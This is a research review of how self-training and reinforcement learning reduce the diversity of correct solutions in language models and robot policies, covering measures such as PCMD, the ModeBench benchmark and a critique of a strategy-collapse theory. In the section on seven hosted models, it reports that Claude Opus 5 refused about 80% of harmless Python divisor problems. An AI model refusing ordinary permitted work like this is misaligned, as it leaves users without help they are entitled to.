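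In experiments by Wu and colleagues, a first round of fine-tuning on reference answers brought three models to between 42% and 66% accuracy on GSM8K. Later rounds on their own correct outputs added 12.3 points for Llama-2, 7.1 for Mistral and 2.7 for Llama-3. The gains in programming were 0.4 to 2.4 points. Accuracy levelled off or fell slightly after four or five rounds.

Most of the improvement seems to have come from making models more reliable on problems they could already sometimes solve. Wu and colleagues collected the problems that a later model solved and the first-round model failed when both always chose the most probable token. The first-round model solved nearly all of these when given up to 64 attempts with random sampling. Havrilla and colleagues likewise found that most of their models of a given size could solve a very similar range of problems if given 96 attempts.

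### Variety usually falls

Wu and colleagues measured variety in Mistral's outputs with three scores: the share of distinct word sequences, the distance between sentence embeddings (numerical summaries of meaning), and, for GSM8K, the share of distinct equations. All three scores fell from round to round. They also fell under direct preference optimization, which trains on pairs of correct and incorrect outputs, and when rounds of the two methods alternated.

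A larger pool of correct outputs contains more repeats, so rising accuracy lowers the share of distinct equations even if the model varies its solutions as much as before. But the same scores fell among incorrect outputs, where the pool was shrinking, and average embedding distance doesn't depend on pool size in this way. The drop in diversity therefore looks real, but it isn't clear how much of it came from the model using fewer methods, because none of the scores sorts solutions by strategy.

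Wu and colleagues also tested generalisation by training Mistral on GSM8K and measuring its accuracy on algebra problems from a competition set. Accuracy fell over the rounds of plain self-imitation. It rose with preference optimization, but the gap in accuracy between the easiest and hardest problems widened. Wu and colleagues suggest that the loss of variety may be responsible, which is plausible but untested. The models may instead have become too specialised in the kind of problem found in GSM8K.

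Havrilla and colleagues report more favourable results. In the smaller model, expert iteration raised pass@96 from 72% to 80%. Part of this gain reflects a poor starting point, because four passes over the human-written solutions had already reduced variety. After two passes, pass@96 was 76%, and 96 samples per training problem contained an average of 3.7 different correct solutions, compared with 2.9 after four passes. Still, expert iteration did no visible harm. Unlike Wu and colleagues, Havrilla and colleagues restarted training each round, removed duplicates and kept the data from earlier rounds. The two studies differ in too many ways to tell which of these choices mattered.

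Rath and colleagues found that, over three runs, rejection sampling raised the number of different final answers per problem by about 0.56, while GRPO lowered it by 1.30. But a GSM8K problem has only one right answer, so the extra answers were wrong. Among correct outputs, 51% of three-word sequences were distinct after rejection sampling and 44% after GRPO. This compares two trained models with each other, so it doesn't show whether rejection sampling increased variety among correct solutions or only reduced it less than GRPO did.

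### Narrowing on fixed data

Wu and colleagues trained the same model for five rounds, so some of the narrowing may come from the amount of training. In *Weight Ensembling Improves Reasoning in Language Models*, Dang, Baek and colleagues (2025) found that narrowing can also happen without repeated rounds of self-training. They fine-tuned two small models, Gemma-2-2B and Qwen-2.5-0.5B, for ten passes over a fixed set of 30,000 maths examples. Pass@1 kept rising, but pass@4 and pass@32 peaked early and then fell.

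On a single problem, pass@1 and pass@4 rise and fall together, so they can only move in opposite directions if training affects some problems differently from others. Suppose a model solves each of two problems half the time. Its pass@1 is 50% and its pass@4 is 94%. If training raises its success rate to 100% on one problem and lowers it to 10% on the other, pass@1 rises to 55% but pass@4 falls to 67%. Dang and colleagues saw Gemma's success rates spread apart in this way during fine-tuning.

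They also took 100 samples per problem from Gemma and measured the variety of its final answers, sequences of arithmetic operations and text embeddings. Variety declined on all three measures as training went on, and the model put most of its probability on a single line of reasoning for each problem. The sequence of operations is a better sign of method than wording, since two strategies for the same problem usually need different calculations.

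Dang and colleagues suspect overconfidence. When a simple classifier can separate its training examples perfectly, gradient descent goes on increasing its weights, and its probabilities approach 0 and 1. A language model that already predicts its training solutions well can similarly lower its loss by becoming still more certain of them. The effect on pass@k was milder when they trained a 7-billion-parameter model for five passes over 114,000 solutions. Its outputs narrowed as well, but pass@k only rose more slowly instead of falling. (Averaging the weights of an early and a late checkpoint recovered most of the lost pass@k in the small models.)

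Khan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *TMS*, stress that ordinary supervised fine-tuning also gives each problem only one reference solution, even when many are valid. If the reference for the digit-7 question uses method A, method B gets no direct support and can lose probability.

Supervised fine-tuning on competition maths raised the accuracy of a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model from 48.1% to 62.4%, while the entropy of its final answers fell from 2.45 to 0.85. Some of that fall is harmless, because a model that always gave the one right answer would have zero entropy however varied its methods were. But GRPO reached slightly higher accuracy, 63.5%, with an entropy of 1.35, so the rise in accuracy doesn't explain the whole fall. Pass@100 rose from 62% to 66% under supervised fine-tuning and to 73.9% under GRPO.

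The training loss was a misleading sign of convergence in this experiment, because the model's behaviour on other inputs kept changing as the loss settled. Between steps 1,000 and 5,000, the loss on the training solutions fell from 0.42 to 0.04, while the loss on held-out reference solutions rose from 0.44 to 0.98. Accuracy on the maths problems was still improving, but accuracy on science questions that the training didn't cover fell from 52.3% to 45.2%, having started at 66.9%.

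The alternative, *trajectory-mixed supervision*, first runs ordinary fine-tuning and saves ten checkpoints. Each checkpoint answers every training problem. A fresh copy of the original model then trains on a mixture of targets, a quarter from the reference solutions and the rest from the checkpoints' answers. The method does not filter out wrong answers. It gave 62.8% accuracy, an answer entropy of 1.28 and a pass@100 of 74.0%, close to GRPO on all three.

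The mixture has more targets per problem, and it includes targets closer to what the model would have written anyway. Either difference could explain the improvement.

### One solution per problem, or several

None of these studies varied the number of rewarded strategies while holding everything else fixed. Sheikh (2026), in *Fine Until Fine-Tuned*, came closest by varying the number of correct solution texts per problem. Sheikh trained Qwen3.5-9B-Base on its own correct solutions to maths problems outside the test set, in one round of 140 updates with 32 examples each. The model already solved 94.7% of the test problems before this training.

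Sheikh trained one copy of the model, the "drilled" model, on 579 solutions, one per problem, about eight times each. A second copy was trained on the same problems in the same order and equally often, but each time with a solution drawn from eight different correct ones. A third was trained on 4,480 different solutions once each. All three had almost the same accuracy afterwards, so Sheikh then trained them further on something unrelated.

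| Accuracy | Drilled | Fresh solution at each visit | Each solution once |
|---|---|---|---|
| After the maths training | 95.4% | 94.6% | 94.6% |
| After one pass of instruction tuning | 86.0% | 95.0% | 94.8% |
| After 20 updates of instruction tuning at three times the learning rate | 59.3% | 94.9% | 94.7% |
| After 20 updates on bare answers at that higher rate | 22.5% | 94.2% | 94.8% |

The copy given fresh solutions did much better than the drilled one. It should have done worse if several correct targets per problem made training unstable. In two repeat runs the drilled model again lost more accuracy than the others, although the size of the loss varied widely. After the harsher instruction tuning, five updates of further reasoning training restored almost all of the drilled model's accuracy, so it had not lost the underlying ability.

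The eight solutions to a problem may all have used the same method with different wording, so the experiment doesn't show what effect training on several strategies would have. It also concerns robustness to later training. Still, it makes it hard to argue that conflicting texts are harmful in themselves.

### The case of text-davinci-002

An early dispute about the causes of narrowing concerned text-davinci-002, a version of GPT-3 that OpenAI had tuned to follow instructions. The essay *Mysteries of mode collapse* documented how little the model's outputs varied. The model gave almost the same reply each time it was asked "are bugs real?", even with ordinary random sampling, and it often put more than 99% of its probability on one next token. When asked for a random integer between 0 and 100, it strongly favoured 97, whereas the original GPT-3 spread its probability fairly evenly. Moderately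 flattening the probabilities during sampling made little difference, and flattening them further produced nonsense.

The essay originally blamed reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model against a reward model fitted to people's judgements. Its author later learned from several sources that OpenAI had not used RLHF on this model, and added a correction. OpenAI had instead fine-tuned it on samples that people rated highly. This is close to rejection sampling with human raters in place of a checker, although some samples may have come from other models.

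A later comparison added text-davinci-003, which OpenAI did train with RLHF. On the prompt that had so often produced 97, text-davinci-003 did not favour that number. Across four random-number prompts, the base model's answers were not consistently more varied than those of the two tuned models. The conclusion was that this kind of narrowing was more common in the model without RLHF.

Critics replied that the comparison relied on next-token entropy, which can stay high even if all of a model's stories end in a wedding. The comparison also used few prompts, and OpenAI had published little about how the two models' training differed. The case shows that outputs can be very narrow without reinforcement learning in the model's own training, but it can't show which method narrows them more.

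### Model collapse, filters and old data

Model collapse comes from a loop like expert iteration, but without the filter for success. According to *No Model Required* (2026), an earlier study found that diversity falls in proportion to the share of generated text. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) reports that the damage can appear after only a few rounds.

A filter for correctness protects accuracy but not the balance between A and B, and a filter that ranks outputs can shift that balance. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences* (2024) proves that retraining on outputs selected by a reward model maximises the expected reward, so if the selection always favours A slightly, A should gradually replace B. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Adversarially Curated Data* (2025) reports a similar shift in an image generator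 with ten classes, which produced more and more aeroplanes, the class that the selection favoured.

People's preferences, and therefore the reward, may also change in response to what the model shows them. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences* (Wei, Xie and colleagues, 2026) shows that the system still converges in this case. If all the training data are curated outputs, it moves toward one of several end states, each with a single surviving output, and an early advantage decides which output survives. If every round includes enough reference data, the system reaches the same equilibrium from any starting point.

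A simple calculation shows why old data help. Suppose a fifth of each round's data comes from a fixed set with 60% A and 40% B, and the rest from the newest successes. If the model fits the mixture exactly, the expected gap between A's share and 60% shrinks by a fifth each round. A run that had drifted to 90% A would return to about 70% on average after five rounds.

Havrilla and colleagues instead added each round's successes to all the earlier ones. With rounds of equal size, new samples make up half of the data in round 2, a third in round 3 and 1/t in round t. Chance then matters less and less. If each round adds N successes and the model fits the accumulated data exactly, the expected diversity in round t is

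expected new H = (1 − 1/(N t²)) × H.

With N = 20, these factors multiply to about 0.92 no matter how many rounds follow, so only 8% of the diversity is lost on average. Training on the newest samples alone would lose 64% in 20 rounds. With accumulation, however, the shares settle wherever the early rounds left them rather than returning to 60/40.

### Policies that kept changing

Among these experiments, the plain reinforcement-learning run that Zeng and colleagues used for comparison gives the best evidence of a policy that didn't settle. They took 32 samples per validation problem at many checkpoints and looked for problems that one checkpoint solved at least once and a later one did not. The proportion of such problems was often above 10% and reached 35%. Later checkpoints also solved problems that earlier ones had failed.

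Some of this is sampling noise. If a problem's true success rate is 1 in 32, one set of 32 samples will contain a success and the next will contain none about 23% of the time, even if the model hasn't changed. Noise doesn't explain why the wording of outputs became steadily less similar as checkpoints grew further apart. Validation accuracy peaked near step 300 and then declined. The gradients surged in size after step 600, and training collapsed at about step 750.

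RLoop uses these changes as a source of varied solutions. In each round, it collects correct outputs from several checkpoints of a 200-step run. It then discards the trained model and fine-tunes the model from the start of the round on the correct outputs for hard problems. After three rounds, average accuracy on four maths benchmarks was 34.4%, compared with 31.5% after 600 steps of plain reinforcement learning. Pass@32 was 55.7%, compared with 48.3% for plain reinforcement learning and 47.6% for the base model. Gradients stayed small over 800 steps.

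Within each 200-step run, RLoop's models forgot problems about as often as those in the plain run, so the method did not stabilise the reinforcement learning itself. RLoop probably stayed stable because each round ended before the policy had moved far. The comparison doesn't separate the effect of the restarts from that of selecting hard problems, and the largest gain was on the benchmark that Zeng and colleagues also used to choose checkpoints.

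Nobody reported a model that switched from one method to another and back. But none of these studies tracked how often the model used each method, so they could have missed such a cycle if accuracy stayed level.

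## Controlled experiments that count distinct correct solutions

Experiments that sort correct outputs by method avoid a weakness of entropy, which can be higher for a policy that uses one method than for a policy that uses two. Suppose a policy always answers the digit-7 question with method A but chooses among 16 equally likely wordings. Its output entropy is log 16, about 2.8. A policy that splits evenly between A and B, with one fixed wording for each, has an entropy of only 0.69.

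Different measures of variety can also give conflicting results for the same outputs. *Preserving Reasoning Diversity in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards via Adaptive Replay* (2026) compares correct GSM8K solutions from a Qwen2.5 model before and after training. GRPO lowered the variety scores for equations (from 0.59 to 0.38), word sequences (from 0.45 to 0.29) and embeddings (from 0.032 to 0.016). Another training method scored 0.24 for word sequences, below GRPO's 0.29, but 0.100 for embeddings, about three times the original model's score.

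Pass@k doesn't reliably measure the diversity of correct solutions either. *EliteReplay* (2026) uses a fixed rule to identify each solution's strategy from its structure. One training method produced 9.1 distinct correct strategies per question and another produced 6.2, although their pass@128 scores were nearly the same.

### Pairwise correct-mode diversity

d'Aliberti and colleagues measure variety with PCMD, which has the same formula as the diversity H in the drift calculations but covers only correct outputs. If q_c is the share of correct outputs that use mode c, then

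PCMD = 1 − Σ q_c².

For a 50/50 split between A and B, PCMD is 1 − (0.25 + 0.25) = 0.5. For a 90/10 split, it is 1 − (0.81 + 0.01) = 0.18, and for a policy that uses only A, it is zero. Dividing 1 by (1 − PCMD) gives an effective number of modes, which is 2 for the even split and about 1.2 for 90/10.

In practice one estimates PCMD from a sample. With n correct outputs, of which n_c use mode c, the estimate is

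1 − Σ n_c(n_c − 1) / [n(n − 1)].

Five outputs of A and two of B give an estimate of 1 − (20 + 2)/42, or 0.48. The estimate requires at least two correct outputs per problem, so an average PCMD leaves out problems the model rarely solves, and training can change which problems those are.

Counting the different correct methods in a set of samples would be misleading, because a more accurate model has more chances to show variety. Suppose a policy succeeds 10% of the time before training, using methods A and B equally often. After training it always succeeds, but uses A 90% of the time and B 10%. Eight samples contain 0.67 different correct methods on average before training and 1.57 after it, even though PCMD has fallen from 0.5 to 0.18.

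PCMD doesn't identify the leading mode, so it would stay at zero if a policy switched from always using A to always using B. It also doesn't show why a mode is missing. *Locked at the Entrance, Open Inside* (2026) criticises earlier diversity counts for not distinguishing between a model that never starts a method and one that starts it but then goes wrong.

### ModeBench

ModeBench, the benchmark by d'Aliberti and colleagues, contains five kinds of problem. The table's last column gives the average number of known modes per test problem at the easiest level. Some problems may have more modes than the known ones.

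| Domain | Task | Two correct answers share a mode if | Known modes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Graph colouring | Fill in missing colours so that no two connected points match | every point has the same colour in both | 6.3 |
| Countdown | Combine given numbers to reach a target | the expressions differ only in order, as 3 + 6 and 6 + 3 do | 4.5 |
| Python factors | Write a one-line function that returns a divisor of each of four numbers | the functions return the same four divisors | 229 |
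| MathIR | Choose operations that solve an equation | the equation goes through the same intermediate forms | 5 |
| PantryPlan | Choose ingredients that meet nutritional limits | the ingredients are the same | 18 |

One MathIR problem is to solve x/2 − 9 = −1. Adding 9 and then doubling gives x = 16, and so does doubling first and then adding 18. These two routes differ in the same way as methods A and B. Modes in Countdown are also different routes to the same result. For example, 3, 6 and 9 make 18 as 3 + 6 + 9 or as 9 × 6 ÷ 3. In the other domains, each mode is a different correct answer, and the number of modes can grow quickly. Given the numbers 18, 82, 91 and 93, a Python function can return any of four divisors for 18 and either of two for each of the other numbers. That makes 32 modes.

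In Python, returning 2 for 82 counts as a different mode from returning 41, although both express the factorisation 2 × 41. When d'Aliberti and colleagues repeated some of their analyses with coarser definitions of a mode, the results for Python changed the most.

Each domain has five difficulty levels, with 384 training problems and 128 test problems per level. Level 2 adds complications to Level 1, such as a fourth missing colour. The researchers chose Levels 3 to 5 so that untrained models of 3, 7 and 14 billion parameters would succeed about as often as a model of 0.5 billion does on Level 1. They achieved this in every case except Level 4 of MathIR.

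The training prompts ask for a final answer without an explanation, and in PantryPlan that answer is six binary digits. The benchmark therefore measures variety among short answers that a program can check. A model that writes pages of reasoning might behave differently.

### Fewer modes after training

d'Aliberti and colleagues trained models of 0.5, 1 and 3 billion parameters, in most cases with five random seeds per condition. Each run went through the 384 problems eight times, which made 3,072 updates, and each update used 16 samples for one problem. They compared GRPO with two relatives. Dr. GRPO leaves out the division by the standard deviation. MaxRL divides by the group's mean reward instead, so a success counts for more when successes are rare.

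For Qwen2.5-3B, the largest of these models, PCMD fell in 14 of 15 comparisons across three training methods and five domains. The biggest change was in Python, where the model solved 73 of the 128 test problems in more than one way before training and as few as 22 afterwards.

Accuracy generally held or rose. Under Dr. GRPO, the average success rate of a single output rose in all 15 combinations of model and domain. But under both Dr. GRPO and GRPO, the number of modes beyond the first found in eight samples fell by 98–99% for the smallest model and by 42–72% for the two larger ones.

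It makes sense that the training methods give similar results. The paper proves that in the simple softmax model, Dr. GRPO and MaxRL follow the same average path at different speeds. Any initial lead grows along this path.

But the real models narrowed much further than the simple equations predict. The smallest model ended its Dr. GRPO runs with an average PCMD of 0.004, which for two modes corresponds to a split of about 99.8 to 0.2. In the earlier softmax example, A led B by only about five to one when accuracy reached 99%. The real model was far less accurate, producing a correct answer within eight attempts on only 44% of the problems. Different starting shares could explain part of the gap. The equations also leave out sampling noise and the weights that all outputs share, and either could speed up the narrowing.

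The sampling settings alone do not explain the missing modes. d'Aliberti and colleagues sampled from the smallest model after Dr. GRPO training at temperatures from 0.5 to 2, where a higher temperature flattens the token probabilities. PCMD never exceeded 0.021 in the four domains where they could measure it. Taking 32 samples instead of eight changed it by at most 0.010. For graph colouring and PantryPlan, they also compared 64 new samples per problem from before and after Dr. GRPO training, and PCMD had fallen in all 30 runs.

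In Python, the smallest model lost even its variety of wording. At the start, eight samples for a prompt contained 7.99 different texts on average. Later, in all five runs, the eight samples for each prompt were identical. One run solved every test problem and another solved only 17.2%. The average was 33.8%, which is what one run at 100% and four at 17.2% would give.

These Python runs had converged, because a group of identical samples produces no update whether its answers are right or wrong. Only 1.5% of the Python groups contained both right and wrong answers during training, so the model had very little to learn from.

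### Seven hosted models

d'Aliberti and colleagues also tested seven models through their providers' services: GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-5.4, Grok 4.3, Kimi K3, DeepSeek V4 Pro, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Opus 4.8. On Levels 1 to 3, these models got 99.1% of the questions right, with a mean PCMD of only 0.232, equivalent to about 1.3 equally common modes. The most varied model with fewer than 2 billion parameters had a PCMD of 0.570 but answered only 27.3% of its prompts.

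The accuracy figure comes from a version of the checker that first corrects differences in formatting. With strict grading, at least one of GPT-5.6 Sol's eight attempts was correct on 95.8% of Level 1 problems but only 77.5% of Level 2 problems. Claude Opus 5 refused about 80% of the requests in Python, so those refusals cannot have been counted as failures in the 99.1%. When the researchers posed the same problems more plainly, Claude Opus 5 almost never refused and was nearly always right.

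Strict grading doesn't explain the narrowness, because GPT-5.6 Sol averaged 1.16 different colourings in eight attempts at Level 3, where all its colourings were valid. Two correct answers to the same problem matched 95.1% of the time, compared with about 19% if answers were spread evenly over the valid colourings. Asking many more times helped little. With 512 attempts per problem, the model found 1.72 colourings on average at Level 3. In Python it found 1.34 modes out of about 355.

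These measurements can't show which stage of training caused the narrowing, because the developers have not published enough to reconstruct the training. A single set of measurements also can't show whether variety fell suddenly, fell gradually or was never there.

The measured variety also depends on the prompt and on whether the model reasons explicitly. When the researchers removed hints from the MathIR prompts, eight correct answers from GPT-5.6 Sol contained about 0.87 more modes on average. Switching off explicit reasoning raised the PCMD of Grok 4.3 from 0.154 to 0.364 but lowered that of GPT-5.6 Sol from 0.226 to 0.145.

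For every pair of models, four answers from each contained more modes than eight answers from just one of them did on average. This suggests that the problems don't each have a single obvious answer, because mixing models would not have helped if they had all settled on the same answers.

### Robots with several ways to succeed

Modes are easier to recognise in robotics, where a program can record whether an arm passed an obstacle on the left or the right. In *Behavioral Mode Discovery for Fine-tuning Multimodal Generative Policies*, Longhini, Emukpere and colleagues (2026) tested how standard fine-tuning affects multimodal policies before trying their own regulariser. They took diffusion policies trained on varied demonstrations and fine-tuned them with reinforcement learning in simulation.

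In *Reach*, an arm touches a ball after passing an obstacle on either side. In *Lift*, an arm stands a peg upright and can grip it from either of two sides. In *ANYmal*, a four-legged robot has to walk to any one of four goals. In *Avoid*, an arm crosses a table full of obstacles by any of 24 routes. *Kitchen* requires three out of four chores, such as moving a kettle or switching on a light, in any of 24 sequences.

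Two of the fine-tuning methods leave the original policy unchanged. Residual training learns small corrections to its actions, and steering learns which random noise to feed into the policy. Direct training changes the policy's weights and has two versions here, one with two denoising steps and one that trains the last ten steps.

Each entry in the table gives the success rate, its standard deviation over three runs, and the average number of modes in which the policy succeeded at least 80% of the time.

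| Task (possible modes) | Residual | Steering | Direct, 2 steps | Direct, 10 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reach (2) | 100 ± 0%; 2.0 | 98 ± 0%; 2.0 | 93 ± 1%; 2.0 | 99 ± 0%; 2.0 |
| Lift (2) | 100 ± 0%; 1.0 | 78 ± 3%; 0.7 | 99 ± 1%; 1.0 | 100 ± 0%; 1.0 |
| ANYmal (4) | 98 ± 1%; 3.7 | 100 ± 0%; 1.0 | 99 ± 1%; 1.3 | 100 ± 0%; 1.7 |
| Avoid (24) | 98 ± 3%; 1.0 | 100 ± 1%; 2.0 | 100 ± 0%; 6.3 | 100 ± 0%; 1.0 |
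| Kitchen (24) | 100 ± 0%; 1.0 | 99 ± 1%; 1.0 | 56 ± 41%; 0.7 | 100 ± 0%; 1.0 |

Fine-tuning reduced variety most clearly in *Avoid*. The original policy already succeeded 94% of the time and handled 20 of the 24 routes reliably. Residual training and ten-step direct training raised success to 98–100% but left only one route. The original *Kitchen* policy had less variety to lose, because it never completed three chores and already favoured a few sequences. After fine-tuning with any of the four methods, the only successful sequence was kettle, burner, light switch.

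The number of modes can be low even when the policy hasn't narrowed. In *Lift*, steering still used both sides almost equally, but it often failed to reach 80% success on either.

These modes were also not all equally good. Longhini and colleagues suspect that training in *Avoid* favoured shorter routes. They discounted future rewards by a factor of 0.99 per decision, so a reward that arrives 20 decisions later is worth about 18% less. If the shorter routes earned more as a result, reward maximisation should eliminate the longer ones. *Lift* is a better test of equal alternatives, since both sides of the peg seem to offer the same reward. Residual training on that task ended up using just one side in all three runs.

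Every method kept both sides in *Reach*, which shows that narrowing isn't inevitable, although two-step direct training used them less evenly in some runs. Longhini and colleagues think the policy explored both sides enough through its own randomness to improve them together.

Some runs failed at the task itself. Two-step direct training in *Kitchen* averaged 56% success, with a standard deviation of 41 points. In a simpler navigation task with four goals, the researchers rotated the goals by 45 degrees from their positions in the demonstrations. Steering then averaged 33% success with a standard deviation of 47 points, which is consistent with one perfect run and two complete failures. The failed runs probably never learned the new task, rather than learning it and then collapsing.

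### Does narrowing lead to a stable policy?

In most of these experiments, the trained policy succeeded at least as often as before but in fewer ways. The longer ModeBench runs suggest that this end point is stable. When d'Aliberti and colleagues extended Dr. GRPO training of the smallest model from eight passes to twelve, average PCMD went from 0.004 to 0.013, and the share of problems the model solved within eight attempts went from 44.4% to 43.4%.

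The Python figure fell from 33.8% to 18.2%. That may only mean the one lucky run didn't recur, because 18 other Python runs in the same study all ended at about 17%.

Even if PCMD is near zero at every checkpoint, the dominant solution could change from one checkpoint to the next. The robot results have the same weakness, since a single evaluation at the end can't show whether the policy has settled or is still changing. Fixed, equal rewards give no reason to expect regular cycles, but ruling them out requires tracking which solution is dominant throughout training.

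Two studies kept such a record for models' output styles. *Echo Chamber* reports that small maths models quickly settled on the format of one of their pretraining datasets, whatever the mixture of datasets. With a stronger KL penalty, the same format still dominated, but some outputs in another format remained. *Towards Revealing the Effectiveness of Small-Scale Fine-tuning in R1-style Reinforcement Learning* (2025) tracked styles such as pausing to say "Wait", which disappeared between steps 20 and 40 of one run. In another run, a style of short answers stayed at about 20% after the shares had settled, and the original model's style returned after step 100 as training neared convergence. These are direct observations of one style taking over and of a mixture lasting, although a single return does not amount to a cycle and a format is not necessarily a strategy.

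Training can settle down without the model losing methods. In *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training*, Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026) trained a small model to simplify strings of symbols one step at a time, then rewarded it only for correct final results. The model learned to merge several steps into one and to carry out independent steps together, and it kept these procedures as a stable repertoire. Rejection-sampling fine-tuning improved quickly at first but then levelled off.

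The main limitation of all this evidence is its small scale. An eight-pass ModeBench run with 16 samples per update uses only 49,152 outputs, so a decline that takes longer to develop would not show up. For Qwen2.5-3B, the learning rate also fell to a tenth of its peak by the end of the run, which makes any policy look stable.

Results were less reassuring when d'Aliberti and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model with MaxRL, once in each of four domains. On Countdown, the share of problems it solved within eight attempts rose from 47% to about 62% and stayed near there, while PCMD ended at 0.001. On graph colouring, it solved about 70% of the problems early in training but only 39% by update 960, and then stayed at around 40%. On PantryPlan, the share solved fell from 88% to 76%.

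Accuracy on MathIR rose from 23% to 37% by update 576, then fell to zero by update 960. At the end, none of 4,096 sampled answers was correct. With only one run per domain, these results can't show that model size or lost variety caused the declines. They do show that accuracy can collapse without a long run and then stay at zero, since a policy that always fails has no successes to learn from.

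## Long training runs that break down, and the rival explanations

The 7-billion-parameter model whose accuracy on MathIR fell from 37% to zero is one case of accuracy collapse. Several teams have also seen accuracy collapse in longer training of reasoning models. *When Speed Kills Stability* (Liu, Li and colleagues at ByteDance, 2025) describes it in four runs that trained a 14-billion-parameter Qwen3 model to use tools. The gradients suddenly became very large, and the standard fixes did not help.

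Huang, Xu and Li attribute such collapses to the loss of strategies. If they are right, rewarding several ways to succeed can eventually destroy accuracy as well as variety. In the rival explanations, the number of successful strategies matters much less or not at all.

### The strategy-collapse theory

For each output i to a prompt, Huang and colleagues compute U_i, the gradient of its log-probability with respect to the model's parameters. The coupling between two outputs is K_ij = U_i · U_j, from the inner-product formula for interference. Two outputs are neighbours if K_ij is positive and their couplings to each output in the sample differ by at most a small fraction of the largest coupling (they used 0.05). Small differences can add up along a chain of neighbours, so two outputs belong to the same strategy only if they have exactly the same neighbours.

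If ν is a strategy's share on a given prompt, its average change per update is

Δν = η ν f,

where η is the learning rate and f is the strategy's *fitness*, which measures how strongly training on all the problems pushes the model toward that strategy. This is the replicator equation again, but fitness now depends on more than a strategy's own success rate. Methods A and B both solve the digit-7 question, yet A can gain on B if most of the other training problems reward direct counting. Huang and colleagues note that a correct but specialised method can lose probability in this way. The single-prompt equations had no such pressure between equally rewarded strategies.

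Theorem 1 covers GRPO and two variants, DAPO and GSPO. DAPO averages over all tokens in a group and uses only groups that contain both successes and failures. GSPO limits the change in the probability of a whole output, adjusted for its length. According to the theorem, as long as accuracy stays strictly between 0 and 1, one strategy soon takes nearly all the probability on a given prompt (at least 1 − ζ) and keeps it for up to 1/η updates. This holds with probability at least 1 − δ, and ζ and δ can both be small.

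Theorem 2 gives the smallest number of usable strategies that a model needs for accuracy P on N test questions. Up to a constant, it is

m N^(P − γ).

Here m is the number of strategies per question before training, and γ is the chance that a strategy for one question can also produce the correct answer to another. If different questions have different answers and a strategy usually leads to the right one, then the strategy is enough to identify which question the model was answering, so a small set of strategies could not distinguish that many questions.

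Theorem 3 covers penalties that keep the policy close to a fixed reference, using either the KL divergence or the Jensen–Shannon (JS) divergence, a symmetric variant of KL. If the best strategy's effective reward exceeds the next best's by a large enough margin relative to the penalty's strength, the optimal policy puts nearly all its probability on that strategy.

Huang and colleagues conclude that training keeps removing strategies until too few remain to sustain accuracy, which then falls suddenly.

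### Do the theorems imply a collapse?

Theorem 2 counts strategies over the whole test set, treating those for different questions as distinct. Suppose there are 500 questions, each with four equally common strategies at the start, and no two questions share an answer. At 80% accuracy, the full bound in the paper's appendix is a minimum of about 1.28 × 500^0.8, or 185 strategies. A policy with only one strategy left for each question still has 500 in total, which easily satisfies the bound, so Theorem 2 gives no reason to expect its accuracy to fall.

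The contradiction that Huang and colleagues derive comes from two incompatible claims in the proofs. Their proof of Theorem 2 relies on an estimate that the policy hardly moves in the period concerned, so each output's probability changes by only a tiny fraction. Under Theorem 1, nearly all the probability moves to one strategy in the same period. These claims conflict at any level of accuracy, so the contradiction cannot show that accuracy must fall.

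The two proofs appear to use different estimates of how far one update moves the policy. One is of order η and the other of order ηL², where η is the learning rate and L is the length of an output in tokens. At the learning rate Liu and colleagues used, one millionth, and with outputs of 1,000 tokens, the first estimate is about one millionth and the second is about 1. This learning rate and output length satisfy the paper's conditions that 1/η be much larger than L and much smaller than L³.

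With the larger estimate, one strategy takes over after about 1/(ηL²) updates, which is a single update in this example, up to constant factors. It then dominates for about a million more updates. A collapse after a long period of improvement would need further explanation. And if one update changed probabilities that much, the first-order approximation behind the derivation would no longer be reliable.

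Theorem 1 also requires strategies to differ in their average advantage. The paper argues that exact ties have probability zero because each output's contribution varies continuously. But under GRPO, every correct answer to a prompt has the same expected advantage, so two methods that always succeed tie exactly. The paper makes an exception for exact structural symmetry, and this looks like such a case. The proof tracks a quantity that rises as probability moves to strategies with a higher advantage. This can show that failing strategies are eliminated, but not whether A or B prevails. Training on other problems might still favour one of them, but this part of the proof doesn't establish that.

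The theory also fixes the set of strategies before training starts, but outputs that once responded alike may stop doing so as the gradients change. Any new method has to count as part of an old group, yet Abdulsalam and colleagues' small model learned new methods during training.

For the KL penalty, Theorem 3 agrees with the exponential formula derived earlier. The theorem makes no prediction when there is no reward gap. Even if the checker rewards A and B equally, their effective rewards could differ because they affect other problems differently. But someone would have to measure that gap in a real run before the theorem could explain a collapse there.

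### The warning index and the runs behind it

Tracking strategy shares directly during training is impractical, so Huang and colleagues propose a cheaper signal, the *Mirrored Entanglement Index* (MEI). For a group of G outputs to the same prompt,

MEI = ‖Σ v_i‖² / Σ ‖v_i‖²,

where v_i is the gradient of output i's log-probability with respect to the model's logits. MEI is 1 if the gradients are at right angles to one another, and G if they are all identical. G was 16 in these experiments. The alarm threshold is 1.013, a three-standard-deviation limit calibrated on two Qwen models and three datasets before RLVR.

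This threshold is very sensitive. For 16 gradients of equal length, it corresponds to an average cosine of only about 0.0009 between pairs. If the readings were independent and normally distributed, a model that wasn't changing would have about a 50% chance of crossing the threshold at least once in 500 updates. A single crossing therefore means little unless MEI stays high or keeps rising. In the GRPO run that Huang and colleagues use as their example, MEI crossed the threshold early and surged later, before accuracy collapsed.

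The table gives their models' accuracy in per cent on AIME 2026 (a mathematics competition), MATH-500 and GPQA-Diamond (science questions with four choices), in that order.

| Training | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | Qwen3-4B | Phi-4-mini-reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.3; 64.8; 13.7 | 13.3; 62.5; 13.7 | – |
| GRPO | 9.2; 69.6; 33.4 | 43.3; 81.6; 38.9 | 22.3; 79.9; 18.4 |
| DAPO | 8.3; 70.5; 34.1 | 43.3; 84.3; 44.5 | 25.0; 77.3; 23.0 |
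| GSPO | 9.2; 71.4; 34.3 | 41.6; 79.8; 45.8 | – |
| GRPO with KL penalty | 9.2; 71.8; 31.6 | 43.3; 82.2; 42.3 | – |
| GRPO with JS penalty | 10.0; 71.4; 28.5 | 40.0; 81.8; 44.8 | – |

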